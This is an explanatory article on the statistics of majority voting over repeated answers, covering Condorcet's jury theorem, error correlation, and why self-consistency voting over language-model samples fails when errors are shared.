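# Why Voting Over Repeated Answers Fails When Errors Are Shared

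## Repeated answers, majority votes and the assumption of independence

Majority voting over repeated answers is a way to get a reliable answer from an unreliable source. Someone puts the same question to one person or machine several times, or to many, and keeps the most common answer. Courts with several judges decide this way. Since 2022, many systems built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have done so too. These models can give different answers to the same question from one run to the next.

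The method matters most when a large piece of work depends on many small answers. People can often split a hard question into easier ones and combine the results into a final answer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version of this for training AI systems on tasks too big for a person to judge directly. A human expert asks a series of subquestions, copies of a model answer them, and the expert uses these *subanswers* to answer the original question.

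One of their test tasks shows how a single wrong subanswer can spoil the result. The task is to find where a given number lands after many applications of a permutation of 64 numbers, a rule that sends each number to a number in the set and never sends two to the same place. To find where it lands after eight applications, one can ask where it lands after four, then ask where that result lands after four more. If the first subanswer is wrong, the second question starts from the wrong number. Because two different numbers never land in the same place, answering the second question correctly then guarantees a wrong final answer.

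Other ways of combining subanswers tolerate errors better, since an expert may notice that one subanswer clashes with the rest. But where every subanswer has to be right, small error rates add up quickly. Ten subanswers, each with a 95% chance of being correct and failing independently, are all correct only 60% of the time. The usual remedy is *redundancy*, which means getting several answers to the same subquestion and combining them, usually by vote. Christiano has also proposed this for making AI agents reliable. With three answers to each of the ten subquestions and a majority vote on each, the 60% becomes 93%, but this gain depends largely on the assumption that the answers fail independently.

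### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result about majority votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. A group chooses between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability *p*, above one half, of choosing correctly. The voters are also independent, so learning that one of them was right or wrong does not change the probability that another is right. Under these conditions, if group sizes are odd to avoid ties, the probability that the majority is correct rises toward certainty as the group grows.

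For *n* voters, with *n* odd, the probability that the majority is correct is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum runs over every *k* that makes a majority. With three voters and *p* = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The factor of 3 is there because any one of the three could be the voter who is wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives 0.784, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such voters, it is right about 92% of the time.

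| Probability that one voter is right | 3 voters | 11 voters | 21 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 92.2% | 97.4% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% | 82.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% | 17.4% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 7.8% | 2.6% |

The lower half of the table comes from the same formula. When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a vote makes matters worse, and more votes make them worse still. To see why, suppose that two voters join a group of *n*. They can change the outcome only if the existing majority rests on a single vote. They rescue a wrong majority of one if both are right, and they overturn a correct majority of one if both are wrong. Subtracting the probability of a loss from the probability of a gain leaves

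$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{(n+1)/2}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^{(n+1)/2}\,(2p-1).$$

Every factor in this expression is positive except possibly the last, whose sign depends only on whether *p* is above or below one half. People often picture the theorem as repeated tosses of one biased coin. More tosses make it more certain that the majority will land on the coin's more likely side, whichever side that is.

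The lower half of the table is perhaps not very worrying for voters judged over all the questions they might face. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe in *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter, that a voter who learned he was usually wrong could do better by reversing all his judgments, so general incompetence ought not to last. This remedy doesn't work for a particular question, because someone who is right 90% of the time overall may still be nearly always wrong about certain things, and he can't tell which from his own answers.

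### Random and systematic error

Whether redundancy helps therefore depends on how errors behave when someone asks the same question again. The JCGM, an international committee on measurement terms, defines random error as the part of a measurement error that varies unpredictably when the measurement is repeated. The random error of one reading is the difference between that reading and the average of infinitely many repeats, and the systematic error is the difference between that average and the true value. A bathroom scale whose readings vary by half a kilogram has random error, while one that reads two kilograms heavy every morning has systematic error. Averaging fifty weighings on the second scale would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong weight.

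The same distinction applies to answers to questions. A *random error* varies between repeated answers to the same question, so correct answers can outvote it. A *systematic error* recurs across those answers, though not necessarily in every one, so a vote confirms it. If a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in six runs out of ten, its answers vary, but voting still fails. The 40% row of the table shows that after 21 votes the right answer wins only 17% of the time.

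Whether an error is systematic or random also depends on what stays fixed when the question is repeated. A model may misinterpret one wording of a question every time but interpret another correctly. The error is then systematic if every repeat uses the same wording, and random if the wording varies.

### The counterpart for numerical estimates

Some subquestions ask for a quantity, such as a cost or a date, and there the natural way to combine answers is to average them. Let *t* be the true value, *Y* one estimate, and *μ* the average that estimates would approach if someone asked forever. The expected squared error of one estimate then splits into two parts:

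$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-t)^2\bigr] = (\mu-t)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(Y).$$

The bias is *μ* − *t*, and the variance measures how far single estimates scatter around *μ*. The identity follows from writing *Y* − *t* as (*Y* − *μ*) + (*μ* − *t*) and squaring, because the cross term averages to zero. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) contains the same identity, but with people's responses as the scattered values and a machine's single estimate as the fixed number.

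Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance by *n* but leaves the bias unchanged. If the true value is 100 and the estimates scatter around 110 with a standard deviation of 20, the expected squared error of one estimate is the squared bias plus the variance, or 100 + 400 = 500. For the average of four estimates it is 100 + 100 = 200, and for the average of a hundred it is 100 + 4 = 104, so more repeats bring it closer to 100 but never below.

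Averaging is safer than voting in one respect. The average of several independent estimates never has a larger expected squared error than one of them alone, however biased they are. A vote can do worse than a single answer, because when the answers lean even slightly towards the wrong option, a vote over many of them will almost always choose it.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied the split between bias and variance to language models. Statisticians usually estimate the two by repeatedly training a model on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead asked one trained model the same question repeatedly. For each question in GPQA, a multiple-choice test of scientific reasoning, they collected 320 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Each answer consisted of probabilities over the options, which they averaged in groups of up to 32 answers. Doubling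 the group size halved the variance, as the theory predicts, but left the bias unchanged.

The share of a model's error that is variance is not necessarily the share a vote could remove. Hägele and colleagues report the variance share, which they call error-incoherence, and found that it rose as models reasoned for longer and, on the hardest questions, sometimes rose with model size. The figure needs careful reading when answers are single letters. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, pointed out that the bias term vanishes whenever a model's most common answer is correct, so all the remaining error counts as variance. When they ran the original code on invented data, a model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, the maximum, while a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125.

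A model that hardly ever changes its answer can therefore score near 1. Such a score also does not guarantee that a vote would help. Nine answers divided equally among three options score 0.940, but a vote over them would pick a winner at random. When Graham and colleagues measured variability in other ways on the original data, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree, it fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families they examined. This casts doubt on the claim about size, but not on the finding that averaging leaves bias unchanged, which follows from the arithmetic.

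### Self-consistency

With language models, voting over repeated answers usually goes by the name of *self-consistency*, which means sampling a model several times on one question and returning the most frequent final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it at Google. They first gave the model a few worked examples, so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. They then drew many responses to the same question. A language model produces text piece by piece, and when the program picks each piece partly at random, the responses can follow different lines of reasoning. Finally they threw the reasoning away and counted the final answers. If *m* responses end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, self-consistency returns

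$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

the answer *a* with the most votes. The procedure needs no further training and no second model to act as judge. It does need answers that a program can match with one another, which suits a number or a multiple-choice letter much better than an essay.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting over 40 answers raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5%, with one answer, to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. These scores are now dated, though the voting procedure has hardly changed. Graham and colleagues measured 94% on the same test for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

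UL2 gained slightly from voting, even though Condorcet's theorem implies that voting should make a voter who is right 4% of the time less accurate. This is partly because accuracy differs from problem to problem, and partly because a mathematics problem has more than two possible answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe an extension of the theorem by Christian List and Robert Goodin in which *p* no longer has to exceed one half. Each voter only has to be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. If a model is right 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over seven wrong answers, then in 40 samples the right answer collects about 12 votes and each wrong one about 4, so the right answer wins. If the model is still right 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, that wrong answer collects about 18 votes and wins.

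Self-consistency thus depends on a hypothesis from Wang and colleagues that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. Textbooks have since repeated this idea with less caution. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the method intuitively by saying that incorrect reasoning is likely to be diverse and to lead to random errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues from the law of large numbers that a vote over independent samples approaches 100% accuracy if a model reasons correctly more than half the time.

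When PaLM's answers to GSM8K problems were decided by a vote over 40 samples, about a quarter were still wrong. On each of those problems, some single wrong answer came up at least as often as the right one. If PaLM had had the same 56.5% chance of solving every problem and its mistakes had been scattered, voting would have brought its accuracy very close to 100%.

Condorcet's condition of independence can fail even when voters do not influence one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading it as a ban on such influence. Voters who never communicate may still have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts, and whatever misleads one of them is then likely to mislead the others. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer recorded by a security camera. Jurors who watch the recording in separate rooms will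 mostly convict him, and adding jurors only makes the conviction more certain. Repeated samples from one language model have even more in common than those jurors, since the same trained network produces all of them from the same prompt. Condorcet's theorem does not cover such cases, so it leaves open how reliable a majority is when its members tend to err on the same questions.

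## What dependence between voters does to a majority vote

Suppose two voters are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%. Now suppose they share a few more errors, so that both are right on 51.1% and both are wrong on 11.1%. Someone who compared their answers to a hundred questions would probably not notice the difference. Yet if every pair of voters in a crowd is related this way, the share of correct votes varies from question to question at least as much as it would among ten independent voters, however large the crowd is.

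The usual measure of this dependence is the *error correlation*, written ρ. It measures how much more often two answerers are right or wrong together than independent answerers would be, over a set of questions. If each of them is right with probability *p*, then

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both right}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

The correlation is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. For the pair above, it is (0.511 − 0.49)/0.21 = 0.1.

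### The effective number of votes

Let $X_i$ be 1 if voter *i* is right and 0 if not. Each $X_i$ has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and by the definition of ρ each pair has covariance ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The share of correct votes, $S_n$, is the sum of the $X_i$ divided by *n*. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and all the covariances. There are *n* variances, and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances if each pair counts once in each order. Dividing by *n*² gives

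$$\operatorname{Var}(S_n) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

For *m* independent voters the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as that of *n* correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ.

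| Voters | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 28.8 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Wang and colleagues took forty votes from PaLM. Forty votes count as about eight independent votes if ρ is 0.1 and about three if it is 0.3. At ρ = 0.3, the first five voters already provide more than two thirds of the benefit that an unlimited number could.

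The variance can also be written as

$$\operatorname{Var}(S_n) = \rho\,p(1-p) + \frac{(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}{n}.$$

Adding votes shrinks only the second term. The same formula holds for averages of numerical estimates, with the variance of a single estimate's error in place of *p*(1 − *p*). As the number of estimates grows, the error of their average approaches the bias that estimates of the same quantity share, which differs from question to question.

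Negatively correlated errors would be better than independent ones, but in a large group the correlation can be only slightly negative. A variance is never negative, so ρ can't be lower than −1/(*n* − 1), which is −0.5 for three voters and about −0.01 for a hundred. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) explains intuitively why three jurors can't all contradict each other. If one juror is right exactly when another is wrong, the third has to side with one of them.

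The effective number of votes describes how widely the share of correct votes varies, but the accuracy of a majority vote depends on how often that share exceeds one half. Calculating this requires knowing how the dependence between voters arises.

### Questions of unequal difficulty

In the simplest model of dependent votes, each question has its own *per-question accuracy*, θ, the probability that one answer to that question is correct. Voters don't influence one another, and their answers are independent given the question. The overall accuracy *p* is the average of θ over the questions.

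Two answers to the same question are both right with probability θ², so over all questions both are right with probability equal to the average of θ². Putting this into the definition of ρ gives

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]-p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)}.$$

ρ is 0 if all questions are equally hard, and 1 if every question is one that voters always get right or always get wrong.

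"Correlated voters" and "questions of unequal difficulty" are therefore two descriptions of the same fact. Suppose that θ is 0.9 on 75% of questions and 0.1 on the other 25%, so that a single answer is right 70% of the time. Someone who knows which kind of question it is learns nothing from the first answer about whether the second is correct. For someone who doesn't know, a correct first answer suggests that the question is easy, and raises the chance that the second is correct from 70% to 87%. A wrong first answer lowers it to 30%. Running a model many times in separate sessions makes its answers independent once the kind of question is known, but they remain correlated for someone who doesn't know it.

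This also explains why Condorcet's two conditions, independence and competence, are so hard to satisfy together, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a fundamental tension. Independence is plausible only if we hold fixed everything that affects all the voters at once, such as the evidence and the wording of the question. But then in some cases these will be misleading, and voters will usually be wrong. If we average over all cases instead, the voters are competent again, but their votes are correlated.

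A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that the model is more general than it looks. Votes are exchangeable if the probability of any pattern of right and wrong answers depends only on how many are right. De Finetti proved that if this holds for groups of any size, the votes behave as if chance first picked a value of θ and the voters then answered independently with that accuracy. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, credits Krishna Ladha with applying this to juries in 1993, and interprets the common θ as a source of information that all the voters share. Repeated samples from one model with the same prompt are exchangeable almost by construction. Votes from different people or different models fit the condition less well, because each voter has its own accuracy on each question.

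The model makes it easy to find what happens as votes accumulate. Condorcet's theorem applies to each question separately, so the majority ends up right if θ is above one half and wrong if it is below, and at exactly one half it stays a coin toss. Averaged over the questions,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P_n = P\bigl(\theta > \tfrac12\bigr) + \tfrac12\,P\bigl(\theta = \tfrac12\bigr).$$

The accuracy of a very large vote is therefore the share of questions that a single voter has a more than 50% chance of getting right, plus half the share where that chance is exactly 50%.

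### Why accuracy and correlation do not fix the limit

This limit can't be calculated from *p* and ρ alone. The three mixtures in the table below all have an overall accuracy of 70% and an error correlation of about 0.57.

| Per-question accuracy | 1 vote | 3 votes | 11 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 75% of questions, 0.1 on the rest | 70% | 73.6% | 75.0% | 75% |
| 1 on 57% of questions, 0.3 on the rest | 70% | 66.4% | 60.5% | 57% |
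| 0.87 on 80% of questions, 0 on the rest | 70% | 76.7% | 80.2% | 80% |
| 0.7 on every question (ρ = 0) | 70% | 78.4% | 92.2% | 100% |

As the number of votes grows without limit, majority voting raises accuracy by 1 − θ on a question where θ, the chance that a single answer is right, is above one half, and lowers it by θ where θ is below one half. If a voter is always right on 57% of questions and right 30% of the time on the rest, voting leaves accuracy unchanged on the first group and lowers it from 30% to zero on the second. If a voter is always wrong on 20% of questions, voting can't lower accuracy on those questions.

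The same thing happens when the correlation is weak. With *p* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1 again, θ could be 0.555 on half the questions and 0.845 on the other half. It is then always above one half, so a large enough vote is always right. But θ could also be 0.8 on 68% of questions and 0.49 on the rest, which makes the limit 68%, slightly worse than a single answer. Eleven votes are then right about 82% of the time, and accuracy takes thousands more votes to fall towards 68%, so a trial with a few dozen votes would not reveal the limit.

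Ten independent voters with an accuracy of 70% would do worse than the first of these crowds and better than the second. The ceiling of 1/ρ is therefore exact for the spread of the votes but only a rough guide to whether the majority is right. The majority's accuracy depends on how much of the variation in θ lies below one half.

### Conditions for a large group to be right

Most research on dependent voters looks for conditions under which part of Condorcet's theorem still holds. If the average correlation between voters falls to zero as the group grows, so does the variance of the vote share, and the share settles near the voters' average accuracy. If that accuracy stays above one half by a fixed margin, the probability that the majority is right approaches one. Ladha proved a result of this kind in 1992, which, as Kaniovski summarises it, puts an upper limit on the average correlation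 that gets stricter as the jury grows. Pivato extended the idea to many other voting rules, including averages of numerical estimates. He showed that the condition can hold when people influence one another through a social network, if the network isn't too densely connected. The condition also still holds after a round of discussion if no individual is too influential.

In these cases, each new voter is nearly uncorrelated with most of the existing voters. But when the votes are repeated samples from one model, the thousandth sample is as strongly correlated with the first as the second was. The average correlation stays at ρ no matter how many samples someone draws, so these theorems guarantee nothing about self-consistency.

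Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asked what happens when voters differ in both accuracy and correlation. Let *p̄* be the average accuracy. For the majority to be wrong, the share of correct votes must fall at least *p̄* − ½ below its average. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can stray far from its mean, then gives

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le \frac{\operatorname{Var}(S_n)}{(\bar p-\frac12)^2}.$$

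If the right-hand side tends to zero, the majority becomes infallible in the limit. Peleg and Zamir also showed that this condition is not necessary. In one of their examples, slightly more than half of the jurors are always right and the rest vote as a single bloc. The bloc keeps the average correlation positive however large the jury becomes, but the majority is never wrong because the reliable jurors can outvote the bloc.

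Peleg and Zamir also found that the majority can't become infallible if the variance of the vote share stays larger than *p̄* − ½. This condition rules out very little. If each juror is right 70% of the time and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then ρ would have to exceed about 0.95 for the condition to apply. For average accuracies between one half and one, they constructed failing juries at every level of remaining variance, so average accuracy and variance can sometimes rule out success but can never guarantee it when some variance remains.

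The exchangeable model alone does not guarantee that a larger group is more accurate than a smaller one, let alone infallible. In one of the three mixtures above, every additional pair of votes makes the majority less accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a sufficient condition for larger groups to do better, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call a tendency to competence. It holds when, for every ε > 0, questions on which θ is ½ + ε are at least as common as questions on which θ is ½ − ε.

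The formula for adding two voters, given earlier for Condorcet's theorem, shows why this works. With θ in place of *p*, the change in accuracy on one question is proportional to

$$[\theta(1-\theta)]^{(n+1)/2}\,(2\theta-1).$$

Two more votes raise accuracy on a question that each voter gets right with probability 0.6 by exactly as much as they lower it on a question at 0.4. The gains therefore cover the losses if, at every distance from one half, questions above one half are at least as common as questions below it. The mixture of 0.9 and 0.1 meets this condition because 75% of its questions are at 0.9. The mixture of 1 and 0.3 doesn't, because it has no questions at 0.7 to offset those at 0.3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The mixture of 0.87 and 0 also fails it, yet voting still helps because more votes can't lower accuracy on questions that voters always get wrong.

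### What correlation does to small juries

Even in a jury of fixed size, a given correlation between jurors can raise or lower the majority's accuracy. Kaniovski considered three jurors who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. If they were independent, the majority would be right 84.4% of the time. With the correlation, it can be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time, so it may do better than an independent jury or worse than a single juror. The accuracy varies because it also depends on how often all three jurors are right together, which the pairwise correlations don't determine.

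To get a definite answer one has to assume something more. Kaniovski's first theorem assumes that there is no dependence beyond what the pairs show, in the sense that all correlations among three or more votes are zero. The probability of a correct majority is then

$$P_n(\rho) = P_n(0) - \rho\,n(n-1)\bigl(p-\tfrac12\bigr)\binom{n-2}{(n-1)/2}\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^{(n-1)/2},$$

where *P*ₙ(0) is the probability for independent voters. For competent jurors the subtracted term is positive, so correlation always does harm. In the example it lowers the majority's accuracy from 84.4% to 78.8%.

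Under the same assumption, enlarging a jury can lower its accuracy before raising it. Putting *p* = 0.75 and ρ = 0.22 into the formula gives 78.2% for three jurors, 78.0% for five, 77.7% for seven and 78.0% for nine. The differences are small, and the series can't continue to eleven because the largest correlation the assumption allows shrinks as the jury grows. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a very large jury with a fixed ρ.

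A mixture of easy and hard questions can produce the same pattern. Suppose that θ, the chance that a single answer is right, is 1 on half the questions, 0.55 on 35% and 0.3 on the remaining 15%. A single answer is then right 73.8% of the time overall, and a majority vote over seven answers only 73.2%. The vote needs seventeen answers to overtake the single answer, but its accuracy approaches 85% as more are added. Adding answers quickly lowers accuracy on the questions where θ is 0.3 and only slowly raises it where θ is 0.55. Someone who tried only three, five and seven answers would therefore wrongly conclude that voting doesn't help.

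Kaniovski's second theorem describes cases in which correlation does no harm. Among all the ways equally competent jurors could have a given correlation, he took the one closest to independence, measuring distance by the squared differences between the probabilities of each voting pattern. As long as this produces valid probabilities, the majority is right exactly as often as if the jurors were independent. In the example with three jurors, the correlation raises the probability that all are right from 42.2% to 47.8% and lowers the probability that exactly two are right by the same amount. Kaniovski's *An Invariance Result for Homogeneous Juries with Correlated Votes* (2008) shows that such cases exist for homogeneous juries of every size.

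These cases are probably more useful as a warning than as a model of real voters. They show that pairwise correlations, which most people would think to measure, don't determine how much dependence harms a majority vote. Daniel Berend and Luba Sapir used the full distribution of votes instead. In 2007 they found a necessary and sufficient condition for adding a randomly chosen juror to improve a randomly chosen group. Applying it requires the probability of every voting pattern, and eleven voters already have 2,048 of them.

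The effect of correlation also depends on how many votes a verdict requires. In *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes*, Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009) found a voting threshold at which correlation doesn't change the chance of a correct verdict. Positive correlation reduces that chance under any lower threshold and increases it under any higher one. For example, if the verdict must be unanimous, three independent jurors with an accuracy of 70% reach the correct one only 34% of the time, but jurors with the same accuracy whose votes always coincide reach it 70% of the time. A high threshold still doesn't cure shared errors, because the jurors whose votes coincide are also unanimously wrong 30% of the time.

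### Opinion leaders

One of the oldest models of dependence gives it an explicit cause. In a model that Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong published in 1989, there is an opinion leader who is right with probability *p*, like everyone else. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise relies on his own judgment. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, worked out what this means for the correlation. Two voters have something in common only if both of them copy, which happens with probability π². Their votes are then identical, and in every other case they are independent, so

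$$\rho = \pi^2.$$

A voter who follows the leader a third of the time therefore has an error correlation of only about 0.11 with other such voters.

The model is also a mixture with two values of θ. Each voter is right with probability *p* + π(1 − *p*) when the leader is right, and *p*(1 − π) when the leader is wrong. A large crowd overcomes the leader's mistakes only if the second probability is above one half. For voters who are 70% accurate, π must therefore be below 0.286.

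Crossing this threshold has an abrupt effect. If everyone copies the leader 25% of the time, voters are still right 52.5% of the time when the leader is wrong, and a large enough crowd is always right. If they copy 35% of the time, that figure falls to 45.5%. A large crowd then repeats each of the leader's errors and is right 70% of the time, no more often than the leader alone. ρ rises only from about 0.06 to 0.12 between the two cases.

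The limit on π becomes tighter as voters become less competent. At an accuracy of 60% it is one sixth, which corresponds to a correlation of less than 0.03. However, Pivato notes that David Estlund found conditions under which opinion leaders make a majority more reliable. The effect then depends largely on how competent the leader is. Karge derived the equation ρ = π² for a leader exactly as competent as the voters, so it does not hold in general when the leader is more or less competent than they are.

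### Voters who share evidence

Jurors who all watch the same misleading recording make the same mistake without copying anyone. Dietrich and List (2004) argued in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that shared evidence is the normal situation in court and on many expert panels. Condorcet's theorem treats each vote as a separate signal about whether the defendant is guilty, but in a courtroom, guilt affects the votes only through the shared evidence.

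Suppose an observer knows that a defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit. She would conclude that the evidence is very misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. If votes were independent given the truth, the first ten votes would not change her prediction about the eleventh.

Dietrich and List compare jurors with an ideal observer, who doesn't know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. They assume that whatever the evidence is, each juror is more likely than not to reach the same verdict as this observer, and that the jurors judge the evidence independently. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1. But the ideal observer may be wrong, because a recording like the one above would mislead him too. The probability that the majority is correct therefore approaches the probability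 that the evidence isn't misleading.

If jurors agree with the ideal observer 90% of the time and the evidence is misleading in a quarter of cases, the result is the mixture of 0.9 and 0.1 from the table. When the evidence is misleading, a juror is right only if he misreads it. The majority of a larger jury is less likely to misread it, so the jury does worse than a single juror in those cases. Adding jurors still raises overall accuracy from a single juror's 70% toward 75%, but never above it.

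A unanimous verdict is also weaker evidence than it would be under Condorcet's assumptions. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, that the evidence points to the truth 95% of the time in either case, and that each juror interprets it correctly 70% of the time. Twelve independent votes for guilt would make guilt more than 99.99% certain. With shared evidence, the same twelve votes raise the probability to just under 95%, and more jurors cannot raise it above 95%. A court that required more than 95% could not convict anyone on the jury's vote alone, even, as Dietrich and List put it, with ten million jurors.

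The argument may overestimate juries, because it assumes that jurors are better than chance at interpreting every possible body of evidence. If most people misread a certain kind of evidence, such as a statistic that seems to mean more than it does, a large jury converges on the misreading, and the majority can be wrong even when the evidence is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about mathematicians who vote on a conjecture. They lack no evidence, since logic alone settles the answer, but they may all find the same false argument convincing.

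A second objection is that voters don't always have the same evidence. Doctors might each run a separate test on the same patient, and if the tests' errors were independent, Condorcet's theorem would still apply. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider this perhaps the only case in which a huge group could be infallible, but doubt that private evidence is ever fully independent once the truth is fixed. In *Independent opinions?* (2013), they distinguish four meanings of independence and argue that the right one depends on how people formed their opinions, including what evidence they had in common.

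Adding a little separate evidence can improve a majority vote more than adding many voters. If the evidence in a case is misleading a quarter of the time, a single jury of any size can be right at most 75% of the time. If three large juries each saw a different body of evidence, equally reliable and with independent flaws, a majority of the juries would be right 84% of the time.

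## Voting over repeated samples from one model

Drawing more samples from one language model adds votes but no new evidence. When the prompt and sampling settings are fixed, the random choices are made afresh for each sample, so the samples are independent given the question. But they all come from the same *answer distribution*, which is the model's probability of giving each possible answer.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, tested whether a model's success rate on a problem varied between sessions by more than chance, as it would if something about a session made the model better or worse at that problem. They used stored answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500, with 256 answers per problem from each of five separate sessions. The extra variation amounted to a correlation of about 0.0007,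 which is negligible. Over the whole set of problems, the error correlation was still 0.40, because some problems are much harder than others.

### The modal answer

As samples accumulate, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability with which the model gives it. The most probable answer, called the *modal answer*, therefore ends up in the lead. A large enough vote is almost certainly right if the modal answer is correct and almost certainly wrong if it isn't. Let $A_n$ be the accuracy of a vote over *n* samples, averaged over a set of questions. If no question has a tie for first place, then

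$$\lim_{n\to\infty} A_n = P_q\bigl(a_q^* = c_q\bigr),$$

where $a_q^*$ is the modal answer to question *q* and $c_q$ the correct one. The right-hand side is the *modal-hit rate*, the share of questions whose modal answer is correct. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) contains an earlier theorem to the same effect. If every question has only two possible answers, the modal-hit rate is the share of questions on which θ, the chance that a single answer is right, exceeds one half. With more possible answers, the modal answer can be correct even when θ is well below one half.

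Suppose a model answers one question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. The remaining 15% is scattered over answers that practically never coincide. On another question the model is right only 30% of the time, but its errors are spread over seven wrong answers with 10% each. If ties are broken at random, a vote is right this often:

| Samples | 40% correct, 45% on one wrong answer | 30% correct, seven wrong answers at 10% |
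|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 5 | 45% | 43% |
| 11 | 43% | 60% |
| 40 | 37% | 92% |
| 100 | 29% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 4% | over 99% |

On the question with 40% correct answers, voting helps slightly at first. The scattered answers rarely get two votes each, so the vote is soon between the right answer at 40% and a wrong one at 45%. With more samples, the wrong answer wins more often and accuracy falls towards zero. On the other question, the right answer has three times the support of any rival, so accuracy rises towards certainty even though a single answer is usually wrong. When there are many possible answers, voting can therefore succeed with an accuracy below one half, but it fails if enough of the wrong samples agree.

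The number of samples a vote needs depends mainly on the gap between the two leading answers. If their probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the likelier one is ahead of the other about 98% of the time once

$$n \approx \frac{4\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

This gives about 1,400 samples for the question where the model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, and about 40 for the second question. With 40 samples, the vote on the second question is right only 92% of the time, because any of seven wrong answers may by chance get more votes than the right one.

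### Early results

The first experiments included models that were usually wrong but still gained from voting. When Wang and colleagues took 40 samples per problem, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.1% to 27.7% for Google's LaMDA-137B and from 60.1% to 78.0% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002. Weak models gained much less on questions with only two possible answers, where all wrong answers are the same. The small UL2-20B went from 53.3% to 54.9% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 50.4% to 50.5% on a task about whether a coin ends up heads. UL2 never found the right answer when asked to join the last letters of four words, and voting left its score at zero.

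Wang and colleagues compared voting with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next piece of text at every step. Greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning, so it can miss the answer the model gives most often when sampled. A vote counts all the sampled lines of reasoning that end in the same answer. In one of their problems, a 60-mile bike trip has a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and the question asks for the distance between the stops. PaLM's greedy response subtracted only the 20 miles and answered 40. Two of its sampled responses reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by first locating the second stop at mile 45.

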